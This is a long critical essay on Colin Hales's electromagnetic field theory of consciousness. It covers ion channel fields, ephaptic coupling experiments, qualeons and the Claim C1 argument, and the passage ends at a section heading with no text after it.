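# Colin Hales's electromagnetic field account of consciousness

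## The problem Hales set out to solve, and the basic ideas

Colin Hales, an electrical engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne, holds that conscious experience is what it is like to be the electromagnetic field of a brain. In his view, the field that nerve cells generate is the physical source of experience, not a by-product of their signalling.

Hales and Marissa Ericson, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, concede in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* (2022) that they cannot explain why or how a field should give rise to experience. This is a large gap in Hales's position. They instead argue for where to look for the explanation.

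### Experience and its correlates

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be something, such as the pain of a toothache or the redness of a tomato to someone looking at it. Hales and Ericson also call it the first-person perspective. They point out that it is an odd thing for a science to explain. Neuroscientists have to explain what it is like to be a brain, but geologists don't have to explain what it is like to be a rock, even though brains and rocks are both made of elements from the same periodic table.

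The hard problem, as the philosopher David Chalmers named it in 1995, is the question of why any physical process is accompanied by experience at all. Someone could know exactly how the brain sorts wavelengths of light, stores the result and produces the word "red", and still not know why experience accompanies any of it.

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists neglected consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, declared that the time was right to study its neural basis. They started from the idea that at any moment some active processes in the brain go with consciousness and others do not, so one can look for the difference. They asked where the relevant neurons are, whether they are of a particular type, and whether there is anything special about their connections or the way they fire.

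Crick and Koch began with vision, since it works in much the same way in humans and the higher primates and had already been the subject of many experiments. Different areas of the cortex respond to the colour, shape and motion of an object, yet we see one object. They guessed that the neurons concerned fire roughly in step, probably 40 to 70 times a second, and that this temporarily binds the features together. They put off defining consciousness or asking what it is for. They also put off the problem of qualia, the private qualities of experience, which includes the question of whether the red you see is the red I see.

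Researchers now call the target of this search the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events that reliably goes with a given conscious experience. In *Towards the Neuronal Correlates of Consciousness*, Koch argues that focusing on them is the fastest way to make measurable progress.

Hales and Ericson credit the programme with most of what anyone knows about consciousness. But they object that we can learn from a correlate, however well established, only that experience goes with a certain activity, not why it goes with that activity and not with some other. They compare this to Newton's second law, *F* = *mA*, which relates the force on a mass to its acceleration but does not explain why the law holds, or what it would be like to be the mass, if it were like anything. They also worry about the evidence. An experimenter observes only a report of the subject's experience,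 whether a spoken answer or some less direct sign, and Hales and Ericson call this "a highly curated form of hearsay evidence". Several rival correlates could fit the same reports.

The main complaint does not depend on accepting field theories. The outlet Closer To Truth raises it in *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, asking whether researchers would have explained consciousness if they proved that one group of neurons was both necessary and sufficient for a particular experience. Crick and Koch might reply that they set qualia aside only temporarily. But they also believed that neural explanations would eventually solve the problem, and Hales rejects that belief. The complaint is a difficulty for him too, because it applies to any theory that ties experience to a physical activity. Hales and Ericson accept that this includes electromagnetic theories.

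### Charges, fields and superposition

Electric charge is a property of the particles inside atoms. Protons carry positive charge and electrons negative, and an atom that has lost or gained electrons is an ion, with a net charge. Charges push and pull on one another at a distance. Physicists describe these forces with an electric field, which has a strength and direction at every point in space. The field at a point, measured in volts per metre, is the force that would act on a unit of charge there.

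Current is charge in motion, and moving charge produces a magnetic field as well as an electric one. To work out the fields, one needs to know where the charge is and how it moves. In *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields* (2014), Hales and Susan Pockett, who has her own field theory of consciousness, stress that Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, depend on the density of charge and current, meaning how tightly each is packed. The brain's endogenous electromagnetic field is the field its own activity produces, as distinct from one that comes from outside, such as from a magnet held to the head.

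When there are many sources, their fields add, and they add with their directions. This is superposition:

**E**(total) = **E**₁ + **E**₂ + **E**₃ + …

Hales uses the example of a sailing boat in *Can computers ever be conscious?*, a podcast interview with Tam Hunt. Say the wind blows from the west at 4 knots and the boat heads north at 3 knots. The boat's motion creates a 3-knot headwind, so the sailor feels a single 5-knot wind from somewhere north of west and cannot feel the two components separately.

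The brain's field comes from a great many small sources, so its strength depends heavily on their directions. A thousand equal sources at a similar distance, all pointing the same way and active together, produce a thousand times the field of one. If they point at random, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically only about 32 times the field of one (the square root of a thousand). This is why field theorists care so much about neurons that act in step.

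### The neuron, and what electrodes record

The membrane of a neuron, or nerve cell, is about 5 nanometres thick and separates the salty fluid inside the cell from the salty fluid outside. At rest, the inside is at about −65 millivolts relative to the outside. The electric field across the membrane is this voltage divided by the thickness. Because the membrane is so thin, even this small voltage gives a field of roughly ten million volts per metre, at the top of the range that Hales and Pockett quote.

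Protein pores called ion channels cross the membrane and let charged atoms through. Many open or close depending on the voltage. If the voltage inside a neuron rises past a threshold, channels open and positively charged sodium ions rush in, making the inside positive for about a thousandth of a second. Other channels then let potassium ions out, which restores the resting state. Meanwhile, the change in voltage opens channels a little further along the neuron, so the pulse travels. This pulse is called an action potential, or spike, and a neuron that produces one is said to fire. At the far end of the neuron, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that opens channels in the second cell and makes it more or less likely to fire.

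All stages of this process involve moving charge, so they all contribute to the field. When Hales began, nobody had settled which contribution dominates, and his answer is the current through the ion channels.

Neuroscientists mostly observe the brain's electromagnetic field through voltages. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field outside the head. The EEG signal is weak and smeared because the skull resists current, as *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* describes. An electrode inside the brain records the local field potential (LFP), which is the voltage in the tissue averaged over space and time. By the usual estimate, given in *Alterations in neuronal activity in basal ganglia-thalamocortical circuits in the parkinsonian state*, the LFP reflects activity in a region several hundred micrometres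 across.

Even an electrode inserted into the tissue does not measure the field itself. Hales and Pockett point out that the electrode is huge compared with the structures around it, damages the tissue as it goes in, and gives only one number, the voltage relative to a second electrode elsewhere. They compare this number to a height, since knowing that someone is 20 metres up doesn't reveal whether they are on a balcony or in a tree. Readings from many closely spaced points would help, because a slowly changing electric field is very nearly the slope of the voltage, which can be worked out from such readings much as the slope of the ground can be worked out from a map of heights. But when Hales and Pockett wrote, no instrument could measure the field directly at the scale of the tissue's fine structure.

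Superposition also makes the size of a recorded signal hard to interpret. According to Herreras (2016), in *Local Field Potentials*, the size of an LFP depends mainly on the geometry of the sources, and less on how closely they synchronise. Two groups of neurons with similar levels of activity can produce voltages that differ by several orders of magnitude, so a large signal does not necessarily indicate high activity.

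### What a field theory claims

Most neuroscientists who think about consciousness look for it in neural firing and synapses. On their view, the pattern of signals produces consciousness, and the surrounding electromagnetic field is a side effect. Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, give the standard comparison of the field to a steam locomotive's whistle, which comes from the engine but does nothing to drive it.

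An electromagnetic field theory of consciousness reverses this. Closer To Truth's *Electromagnetic Field* defines such theories as those that treat minds as identical to the brain's fields or derived from them. Hales takes the first, stronger position. He told Hunt that the hypothesis is that "being those fields" is how a first-person perspective arises. *The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) counts 21 field theories, and there is little agreement among them.

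This claim is much stronger than the claim that consciousness is electromagnetic. Hunt and colleagues, including Hales, observe that atoms hold together and interact through electromagnetism, so any physical theory of consciousness is ultimately an electromagnetic one. Hales and Ericson state this as a formal thesis, Claim C1. Someone who thinks neural firing is enough for consciousness can accept C1, because a spike is also an electromagnetic event. They disagree with Hales about what would happen if the pattern of signals stayed the same but the underlying physics changed. They would expect the experience to survive, whereas Hales holds that it depends on fields of the kind that brains produce.

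Ordinary recordings of brain activity do not settle whether the brain's electromagnetic field influences neurons or is only a by-product of their firing. Neurons that fire in step produce a stronger field, so a brain rhythm that accompanies awareness fits either view. Experiments on ephaptic coupling, the influence of one neuron on another through the electric field without a synapse, are more relevant because they test whether the field ever affects neurons' activity.

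Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, argue that their colleagues came to overlook the brain's electromagnetic field because they measure voltages, treat them as signals, and build models that keep the connections and the firing but discard the physics. (Peter Kitchener is in the same Melbourne department of anatomy and physiology as Hales.) In other sciences nobody confuses such a model with what it represents. A simulation of combustion does not get hot, even if it calculates the heat correctly. In brain science, many people assume that a model leaves nothing out if it transforms signals as the brain does. Kitchener and Hales ask what might be missing and how anyone would find out.

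They say this is an argument for looking in the field, not yet a theory. They grant that computation determines what we experience at a given moment, such as what we see or feel, and deny only that it generates experience. I suspect the combustion example will persuade mainly those who already agree. A simulated fire gives off no heat, but a simulated calculator does add, and the dispute is over whether experience is more like heat or addition.

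### How the work developed

Hales came to the study of consciousness from engineering. He told Hunt that his interest began with a passion for machine intelligence. His University of Melbourne profile, *Dr Colin Hales*, lists earlier degrees from Monash and Brunel and a doctorate from Melbourne, where he is now an honorary fellow.

In his doctoral thesis, *The electric field system of an excitable cell* (2011), Hales asked what physically produces the brain's field at the microscopic scale. He reworked the relevant equations and used them to compute the field around one large, realistic nerve cell as it fired. A conference paper from the same year, Hales, Grayden and Quiney's *The Electric Field System of a Macular Ion Channel Plaque*, shows that the question seemed pressing because evidence was growing that the field affects neurons, but its dominant source was still undetermined.

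The abstract of the thesis mentions learning and cognition but not consciousness. Hales introduced consciousness in a 49-page paper, "The origins of the brain's endogenous electromagnetic field", published in June 2014 in the *Journal of Integrative Neuroscience*. Announcing it to a mailing list in *New consciousness paper* (2014), he called it "essentially my PhD outcome packaged into a journal paper", placed in the context of consciousness. The calculation came first and did not depend on any view about experience, so either the calculation or the claim about experience could be right even if the other is wrong. The article with Pockett, which is about measurement and does not discuss consciousness, followed in December.

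Hales recalls that a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, including Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler, contacted him around 2019. This led to a collection of articles in the Frontiers journals. His paper with Kitchener appeared there in February 2022, and his paper with Ericson in June. The editorial followed in March 2024, and the publisher also issued the collection as a book, Hunt, Schooler and colleagues' *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (2024).

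Hales and Ericson helped edit the collection in which their paper appeared. Johnjoe McFadden, who has a rival field theory, was also among its seven editors. Five of the editors wrote for the collection, and six of its fourteen articles have an editor among their authors. This is not unusual for a themed collection and is not evidence against any particular argument. But the editorial's description of field theories as "promising and growing" came from people who were already working on them.

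## How ion channels produce the brain's field, and what the field does

Hales's account of the field starts at the cell membrane. A resting neuron holds a thin layer of surplus negative charge against the inner face of its membrane and a matching positive layer against the outer face. Dividing the resting voltage by the thickness of the membrane gives the field between them:

*E* = 0.065 V ÷ 0.000000005 m = 13,000,000 V/m.

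For comparison, Hales told Hunt that air breaks down into sparks at about 3 million volts per metre.

A neuron at rest has almost no field beyond its membrane, because the two layers of equal and opposite charge cancel each other's effect outside the gap between them. The field can reach further only if something disturbs the layers, and in Hales's account the current through the ion channels does this.

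### From one channel to a whole cell

Ions in the fluid inside a cell move at random. When a channel opens, the field across the membrane draws nearby ions into the mouth of the channel and through the pore, which takes about a microsecond. Hales compares this to a rifle shot and says the current density rises about 10,000-fold as the ions pass from the fluid into the pore. Channels sit in clusters and many open together, so many of these tiny currents run side by side in the same direction.

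Hales (2014) treats each ion channel as a filament of current. At a distance, its electric and magnetic fields resemble those of a short copper wire running through the membrane. A source like this is a dipole, meaning it has a positive and a negative end. In the 2011 conference paper, Hales and colleagues replaced the channels in one patch of a synapse with filaments, calculated the result and got "a pulsing dipole". They call the result unsurprising and the model extremely abstract, but they wanted a component for building models of whole neurons.

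In his thesis, Hales extended the calculation to a large pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron with long branches called dendrites. He added up the currents through its membrane during a spike and found a single field with a complicated, changing structure that extended outside the cell. He called it "faint". The 2014 paper has a similar calculation for a pyramidal cell from CA1, part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. There he computed the scalar potential, which is the voltage at each point in space, and found that a spike produces what he calls a "sweeping-lighthouse beam" that "illuminates" neighbouring cells at millimetre scales. (The paper also proposes qualeons, supposed composites of field particles that carry experience.)

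The beam then has to do something to the neighbours. A charge *q* moving at velocity **v** feels the Lorentz force:

**F** = *q*(**E** + **v** × **B**)

Ions in tissue move so slowly that the magnetic part of the force is negligible, so only the electric field **E** pushes them appreciably. Hales imagines a neuron firing while another nearby is close to its threshold. The arriving field adds to the field already across the second neuron's membrane. The second neuron becomes less likely to fire if the two fields point the same way, more likely if they point in opposite directions, and is little affected if they are at right angles. One spike could make some neighbours more likely to fire and others less likely, depending on their position and orientation.

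### How far the beam reaches

Hales holds that ion channel currents dominate all other sources of the brain's field because they are so dense. Hales and Pockett argue that, since Maxwell's equations depend on density, a current squeezed through a pore should contribute far more to the field than the same current spread out inside the cell.

The premise is right but the conclusion does not follow. To find the field at a distance, one has to add up the contributions from the whole volume that the current occupies, and a dense current in a tiny volume can contribute less than a thin one in a large volume. For a dipole in a conducting medium, the potential at distance *r* is

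*V* = *I d* cos *θ* / (4π*σr*²),

where *I* is the current, *d* is the length of its path, *θ* is the angle from the dipole's axis and *σ* is the conductivity of the medium. Density does not appear. One nanoamp crossing a 5-nanometre membrane therefore counts 20,000 times less than one nanoamp running along 100 micrometres of dendrite.

Opening more channels does not help Hales's account, because it also increases the current along the dendrite. Charge that enters at a synapse has to flow along the dendrite and leave through the membrane somewhere else. The geometry also counts against Hales. Channels surround a dendrite on all sides, so their currents point inwards from every direction and largely cancel, whereas the current along the dendrite has a single direction.

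Standard accounts of EEG and MEG rely on these longer currents. Pyramidal cells lie side by side in the cortex with their main dendrites roughly parallel, so the currents along them add up. Hales and Pockett correctly point out that decades of work trace the local field potential to currents through the membrane. Goldwyn and Rinzel (2015), in *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields*, give the same origin for the voltage outside neurons. But these accounts do not support the idea of a very short wire. In them, membrane currents matter because they enter and leave the surrounding fluid, and the strength of the source depends on how far apart the entry and exit points are.

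Hales replies that currents outside the membrane are just noise. He and Pockett describe them as diffuse, randomised and 10,000 times slower than the current through a channel. He told Hunt that no current runs down an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, and that instead a field passes from one patch of membrane to the next. Each ion does move mostly at random, like each molecule of air in a wind, but the random motion averages out and the slow drift carries the full nanoamp. Hales and Pockett also grant that Ohm's law predicts currents and voltages well at scales larger than the membrane, which would be strange if there were only noise there.

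The formula also gives a rough estimate of the beam's strength. With a typical conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, one nanoamp along 100 micrometres of dendrite produces a field of about 0.00005 volts per metre one millimetre away. The weakest fields that have altered firing in brain slices are a few tenths of a volt per metre, thousands of times stronger. The beam may well have the shape that Hales computed, but thousands of neurons would have to fire in step for it to have much effect a millimetre away.

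Tissue also screens fields. Hales describes the field as travelling in straight lines through the brain at close to the speed of light, but mobile ions in the brain's salty fluid gather around any exposed charge and cancel its field within about a nanometre. Further away, only the field that accompanies continuing currents remains. According to *Modeling a cell in an external electric field* (Hart, 2014), ions inside a cell cancel an applied field in about a microsecond, after which nearly all of the voltage difference falls across the membrane. Screening therefore both hurts and helps Hales's account, because the fine detail of the field at one membrane cannot cross the tissue, but whatever does arrive is concentrated across the receiving cell's membrane, where the channels can respond to it.

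Hales is right about what dominates within a few nanometres of the membrane. If he said that experience depends on the field at that scale, nothing above would count against him, but his theory would no longer need the millimetre-long beam.

### What a voltage reveals

Hales and Pockett base their comparison of a voltage to a height on the claim that infinitely many different electric and magnetic fields can produce the same potential, and therefore the same recording. They attribute this to what physicists call gauge.

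Textbook gauge freedom runs the other way. The fields come from a scalar potential Φ and a vector potential **A**:

**E** = −∇Φ − ∂**A**/∂*t*  and  **B** = ∇ × **A**

Replacing Φ with Φ − ∂*χ*/∂*t* and **A** with **A** + ∇*χ*, for any smooth function *χ*, leaves both fields unchanged, so many different potentials give the same fields. According to *Mathematical descriptions of the electromagnetic field*, the fields are physically meaningful quantities that can be measured and the potentials are not.

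Hales and Pockett are right that the voltage Φ alone does not generally determine the fields, because the vector potential **A** also contributes. But the brain's fields change slowly enough that the ∂**A**/∂*t* term is negligible, leaving **E** = −∇Φ. A complete map of the voltage would therefore determine the electric field, but not the magnetic field.

The real difficulty is practical, because a few electrodes leave most of that map blank. Hales and Pockett's best example illustrates this difficulty, not the point about gauge. Neuroscientists often model a neuron as a circuit of resistors and capacitors, which accurately reproduces the cell's voltages and currents. But the field around such a circuit would look nothing like the field around a neuron.

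They also want to rework the equations. Ohm's law fails near the membrane, because positive and negative charges do not balance there and ions move by diffusion as well as in response to the field. The request is fair at the nanometre scale. They support it by saying that water is an extremely good insulator, which is true of pure water but not of the salty fluid in a cell, which Hart calls "a good ionic conductor".

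### Early experiments against field effects

The idea that the brain's fields do something is older than Hales's work, but for a long time most neuroscientists thought experiments had disproved it. In the 1940s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that currents spreading through the cortex underlie our perception of shapes. Karl Lashley and colleagues tested this in 1951 by placing gold on the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit the currents. In 1955 Roger Sperry and colleagues cut into the visual cortex of cats and implanted tantalum wires. In both experiments, the animals could still recognise patterns.

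MacIver (2022) replies in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions* that these experimenters disturbed the wrong part of the field. The skull resists current, so the brain's currents should extend further inwards than outwards. The strongest overlapping fields should therefore lie near the centre of the brain, where metal at the surface would hardly affect them.

This would explain the results, but MacIver also has to explain why electrodes implanted deep in the brain usually leave the mind intact, and says their effects are too localised. If a disturbance can be either too shallow or too local to matter, it is hard to say which result would count against the theory. The old experiments are decent evidence against Köhler's large-scale currents but weaker evidence against Hales's fields, because a wire in the cortex leaves most membranes, and the fields across them, unchanged.

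### Testing whether fields change firing

A neuron responds to the difference in voltage between its inside and outside, so a change outside can affect it without any synapse. The effect is small, since a field of 1 volt per metre changes the outside voltage by only half a millivolt along a neuron half a millimetre long. McFadden, in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, points out that this could still affect a neuron close to firing.

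Goldwyn and Rinzel modelled the auditory brainstem, where neurons compare the arrival times of sounds at the two ears. In the model, neurons packed side by side produced voltages of about a millivolt outside the cells, which shifted their neighbours' membrane voltages by a similar amount. This made a neuron less likely to spike if its spikes started near the cell body, and more likely if they started further out. The model neurons were identical, parallel and driven in step, which favours such effects, but the real neurons come fairly close to that.

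Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick (2010) experimented on slices of ferret cortex that were spontaneously producing a slow rhythm. According to Closer to Truth, applying weak external fields strengthened and synchronised the rhythm. Fields of about half a volt per metre, within the range a living brain produces, were enough. The researchers also recorded the slice's activity and fed back a matching field in real time, which made the rhythm more regular, while an opposing field made it less regular.

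Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues (2011) used twelve electrodes to stimulate and record from individual pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields they applied changed the voltage across a resting cell's membrane by less than half a millivolt, but strongly influenced when an active cell fired, especially if the field oscillated fewer than eight times a second.

In both studies the fields came from the experimenters' electrodes, so a sceptic could still doubt that the brain's own fields have the same effect. Chiang and colleagues, in Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University, addressed this doubt in a 2019 experiment that Hunt and Jones (2023) describe in *Fields or firings?*. A slow wave of activity, repeating less than once a second, travelled along slices of mouse hippocampus at about 0.1 metres per second, and blocking the synapses did not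 change its speed. When the team cut a slice completely in two, the wave crossed the cut and continued at the same speed, but it no longer crossed once the gap reached about 400 micrometres.

Synapses and direct junctions between cells cannot bridge a cut, and ions diffuse far too slowly to account for the wave's speed. When the team applied a field opposing the wave's own, the wave stopped. According to *Physiology News*, a field similar to the natural one started a new wave at the same characteristic speed. The *Journal of Physiology* made the team replicate the result before it would publish. Shivacharan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, got a similar result with drug-induced, epilepsy-like waves, which they could block by cancelling the field at the cut.

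This is the best evidence that a field produced by neurons can make other neurons fire. It also suggests a limit on Hales's lighthouse beam, because even the field of a whole population of hippocampal cells, active together, could not reach across much more than 0.4 millimetres. Shivacharan and colleagues warn against assuming that the cortex works the same way, since its cells are less neatly layered, but later experiments in Durand's laboratory found field effects in cortical tissue and in anaesthetised rats.

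Some other cases look more like normal brain function. In the mouse cerebellum, which helps control movement, a spike in a single incoming fibre produces a field that can briefly silence more than a hundred neighbouring cells. In fruit flies, smell receptors in the same hair inhibit one another electrically without a synapse between them.

Koch was unconvinced of the wider importance of these findings when Hunt interviewed him in 2020. He doubted the statistics and effect size in the cut-slice experiment, and compared brain rhythms to the sounds of a beating heart, which are useful to a doctor but which the body does not seem to use. Hunt says that Koch has since changed his mind dramatically, and cites a 2024 paper by Lee, Anastassiou, Koch and colleagues. They applied fields to slices of mouse and human cortex and found that different classes of neuron synchronize with different frequencies.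 This is a substantial advance on the 2011 work, but it again concerns how neurons respond to applied fields, and Hunt himself adds the link to consciousness.

Researchers at MIT have looked for field effects in animals performing tasks, a setting closer to ordinary thought than a brain slice in a dish. MIT News reports that in a 2023 study, an electric field appeared to coordinate what an animal was remembering across two brain regions. In another study described by MIT, animals had to remember which of six positions a dot had appeared in, and the researchers used the recorded activity to estimate the field from moment to moment. They did not manipulate the field in that study, so even if it predicts the neurons' firing, both may simply reflect the same currents.

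### Hunt's speed and information figures

Hunt makes a much larger claim for fields in Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*. He says they spread through grey matter about 5,000 times faster than neural firing. He cubes this number because the brain has three dimensions, and concludes that fields could hold up to 125 billion times more information in a given volume. He adds that this is only a potential density, which the brain may not reach. Hales agreed with these figures when Hunt interviewed him.

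The arithmetic is correct, but the result does not measure information. If one signal travels 5,000 times as fast as another, it can spread through a volume 5,000³ times as large in the same time. How much information a receiver there can get from it depends on how many different states the source can take, how often the source changes, and how well the receiver can distinguish the states from noise. For example, a lamp that flashes once a minute sends no more messages than a drum beaten once a minute, even though light travels almost a million times faster than sound.

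The brain's fields come from currents that change over milliseconds, however quickly their effects spread. The fields are sums of those currents' contributions, so they cannot contain more independent information than the currents do. They usually contain less at a distance, where fine detail blurs.

The field of one neuron reaches the next almost at once, but the second neuron needs time to respond, so activity spreads more slowly than the field does. In Durand's slices the wave moved at 0.1 metres per second, which is slower than a spike travels along most axons.

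### From firing to experience

The slice experiments make it hard to maintain that the brain's field is a mere by-product, at least where cells are tightly packed and active together. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends only on the pattern of neural signals can easily accept this by counting fields as another way neurons signal to one another. Hunt and Jones argue that magnetic and electrical stimulation of the brain alters consciousness, so the brain's own fields must matter. But stimulation also alters firing, so the same person can reply that fields matter only through their effect on firing. Separating the two views would require changing the field without changing the firing and checking whether the experience changed, which none of these experiments does.

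Fields that influence firing more strongly do not seem to bring more consciousness either. Anastassiou told Medical Xpress (2011) that the fields in an epileptic seizure can reach 100 volts per metre and force neurons into extreme synchrony. People often lose consciousness during such seizures.

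## From field to experience: the arguments of 2014 and 2022

The experiments on ephaptic coupling show at most that fields help determine which neurons fire. Hales has made two different arguments for connecting fields to experience. In 2014 he proposed that the field has an aspect that one can know only by being the field. In 2022 he and Ericson argued that a brain contains nothing other than the field that could produce experience.

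### Qualeons

In the abstract of his 2014 paper, Hales suggests that the field around a membrane has an objective side and a subjective side. Instruments record the objective side as ordinary electric and magnetic activity. The subjective side consists of qualeons, which he describes as composites of virtual bosons, and nothing can observe them except by being the field.

A boson here is a particle that carries a force, and the photon carries the electromagnetic force. In the quantum theory of electromagnetism, physicists calculate the force between two charges as an exchange of virtual photons. No detector registers virtual photons, and many physicists regard them as terms in a calculation rather than real objects. Hales proposes that a perception is the collective action of many such particles, as experienced by whatever they make up.

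This would explain why nobody finds redness by opening up a brain, but anyone who identifies experience with something physical can give the same explanation. Someone who thinks experience is neural firing, for example, can say that firing feels like something only to the brain doing it. If qualeons look from outside exactly like the familiar field, no instrument could distinguish a field that has them from one that doesn't. It is also unclear what would hold a composite of photons together, since photons carry no charge and hardly affect one another.

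Sanfey (2026), in *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion*, credits Hales with avoiding panpsychism, the view that all matter is conscious to some degree. Sanfey thinks most field theorists need panpsychism to explain the qualities of experience. But he objects that Hales's structures are highly local, short-lived and uncoordinated, with no stated role in handling information, so it is unclear what they would contribute to human awareness.

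Hales has an answer to most of these objections. He attributes the field to the coherent action of many ion channels, so "uncoordinated" seems wrong. "Local" is debatable too, since Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, class his account with those that attribute consciousness to the brain's entire field. Brevity isn't a fatal objection either, because spikes are also brief and mainstream theorists still rely on them. The objection about information is harder to answer, because a theory of perception needs to connect one arrangement of qualeons with redness and another with pain, and the abstract contains no such connection.

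Sanfey is promoting a rival theory that has its own "condensates", and he also uses that word for the structures Hales called "composites". In a condensate, a large number of particles or vibrations share a single state, so calling Hales's structures condensates is a more specific claim than Hales made.

In 2017, Hales published a book chapter with the same title as the 2014 article. But he and Ericson do not use the word "qualeon" in the main text of their 2022 paper, and they do not include the 2014 article in their reference list. Their new argument starts from what brains are made of and does not depend on qualeons.

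### The argument for Claim C1

Hales and Ericson argue for Claim C1 roughly as follows:

1. Above the scale of the atomic nucleus, a brain consists of space, electromagnetic field and gravitational field.
2. The strong and weak nuclear forces act only inside the nucleus.
3. Gravity is too weak to matter to the workings of a brain.
4. So only the electromagnetic field is left to produce experience.
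5. Every proposed correlate of consciousness is therefore an electromagnetic correlate under another description.

They present this as textbook physics that neuroscientists have been slow to notice. By their estimate, electrons and nuclei take up less than one part in 15,000 of an atom, and the fields of those particles fill the rest. They put gravity at least 16 orders of magnitude below electromagnetism, which is very cautious. For two protons, the ratio of electrical repulsion to gravitational attraction is

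*e*² / (4π*ε*₀*Gm*²) ≈ 10³⁶

at any distance, where *e* is the proton's charge, *m* its mass, *G* the gravitational constant and *ε*₀ the electric constant.

Hales and Ericson then work upwards from particles to atoms, molecules, cells, brains, whole organisms and their environment, with each layer made from the one below. If you took away all the atoms, everything above them would go too, but the particles would remain. On this picture, being a brain means being all the layers beneath it. They compare this to two very different walls built from the same bricks, which are still bricks in both. Unlike bricks, though, fields add up to a single whole.

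Hales and Ericson also conclude that thirty years of research on every kind of correlate of consciousness has supported an electromagnetic theory. They reason that EEG, MRI and implanted electrodes all work by electromagnetic interaction, as do touch, ultrasound and a surgeon's scalpel at the atomic scale. This greatly overstates the evidence, because someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the pattern of neural firing would expect exactly the same recordings.

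### Two rivals, and strong emergence

Hales and Ericson apply C1 to six families of theory. One example is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, for instance to memory, planning and speech. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a neural version and looked for signatures of consciousness such as fast, synchronised firing across distant regions. Hales and Ericson reply that the workspace is an abstraction, and that what actually exists in the brain is one continuous, changing electromagnetic field. The theory also doesn't explain why making information widely available should feel like anything.

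The first point is not an objection to the theory, because its supporters never thought the workspace was made of anything unusual. The second point is a real gap in the theory.

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the theory that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a causally unified whole. Hales and Ericson object that it treats the physical material as irrelevant, although the only things known to be conscious are brains, which are electromagnetic. They also ask how its supporters can use electromagnetic measurements as evidence while denying that electromagnetism delivers experience. The second objection is weak, because astronomers also learn about planets from light without concluding that planets are made of it.

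Integrated information theory also depends more on physics than they suggest. Sanfey describes Adrien Doerig's "unfolding argument", in which a network with feedback loops is replaced by one that has none but produces the same outputs. The theory implies that the original could be conscious and the replacement could not, so consciousness depends on how a system is built. Doerig considers this an objection because the difference would not show in anything the two systems did. Hales faces the same difficulty if he holds that two systems could behave identically but differ in experience because their fields differ.

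Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, had already tried to combine the theory with fields. His example is a photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off. Under the theory as it then stood, it has one bit of integrated information. But the electrons in its wire constantly fluctuate among many states, so the number depends on how finely an observer chooses to divide the system. Barrett argues that consciousness can't depend on an observer's choice, and that the theory therefore needs a measure that applies directly to a continuous field, though he doesn't supply one.

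Hales and Ericson argue that every family of theories of consciousness ends in strong emergence, in which a whole has a property that cannot be predicted, even in principle, from what is known of its parts. In weak emergence, the ordinary case, enough knowledge of the parts would allow the prediction. Hales and Ericson apply this criticism to field theories too, because physicists' equations for the electromagnetic field contain nothing about what it is like to be such a field.

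They are still hopeful, because they think science regularly turns strong emergence into weak. Their example is the flight of the bumblebee, which was once a mystery and is now explained by turbulence. But nobody had shown that a complete account of wings and air would fail to predict bumblebee flight, whereas the worry about experience is that a complete account of the brain would fail to predict it. Past solved mysteries give some reason for optimism, but none is a clear case of strong emergence turning into weak.

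### Testing C1

If everything above the scale of the atomic nucleus is electromagnetic field, then so are livers and rocks. Hales and Ericson accept this and add cars, lunch and piles of dirt. They reply that C1 is not a theory of consciousness. Brains have fields of a special complexity, and even within a brain much of the activity is unconscious, presumably because it lacks some further structure in the field. They leave the task of identifying that structure to existing theories. This is consistent, but C1 then does nothing to narrow the search that Crick and Koch began, because a neuroscientist who accepted it would still have the same candidates for the activity that goes with experience.

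The inference from what a brain is made of to what produces experience is also open to doubt. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do in relation to one another, whatever the parts are. If every chess set were wooden, every checkmate would be an arrangement of wood and nothing else, but the properties of wood would not explain checkmate. A functionalist would say that the properties of the field likewise do not explain experience.

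Hales and Ericson answer that the human brain is the only proven case of consciousness, so nobody is entitled to assume that its material can be swapped. This is a fair warning, but one case can't show which of its features matter, and the brain is also warm, wet, alive and full of feedback loops. Jones and Hunt attack functionalism more directly, arguing that computations are abstract relations while images are qualities we experience, so it is unclear how one could be the other. If this argument works, it counts against explaining experience by computation, but it doesn't show that voltages explain it any better.

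Hales and Ericson also shift between two meanings of "field". In *Sensing Qualia*, a critic who finds field theories intriguing still suspects that the brain's fields are by-products and do not drive thought. Hales and Ericson answer this kind of view by arguing that the field can't be a side effect of cells made of something else, because the cells are themselves fields. But the critic means the field that neural activity produces, whereas C1 is about all the electromagnetism in the tissue, including what holds its atoms together. The atomic fields are much stronger. The proton in a hydrogen atom exerts a field of about 500 billion volts per metre at the electron's typical distance, some 40,000 times the field across a resting membrane. A brain that has just died still has nearly all of its atomic fields. So even if C1 is true, it gives no special support to the field that Hales traced to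 ion channels, which is the one his theory is about.

### Is a brain really all electromagnetic field?

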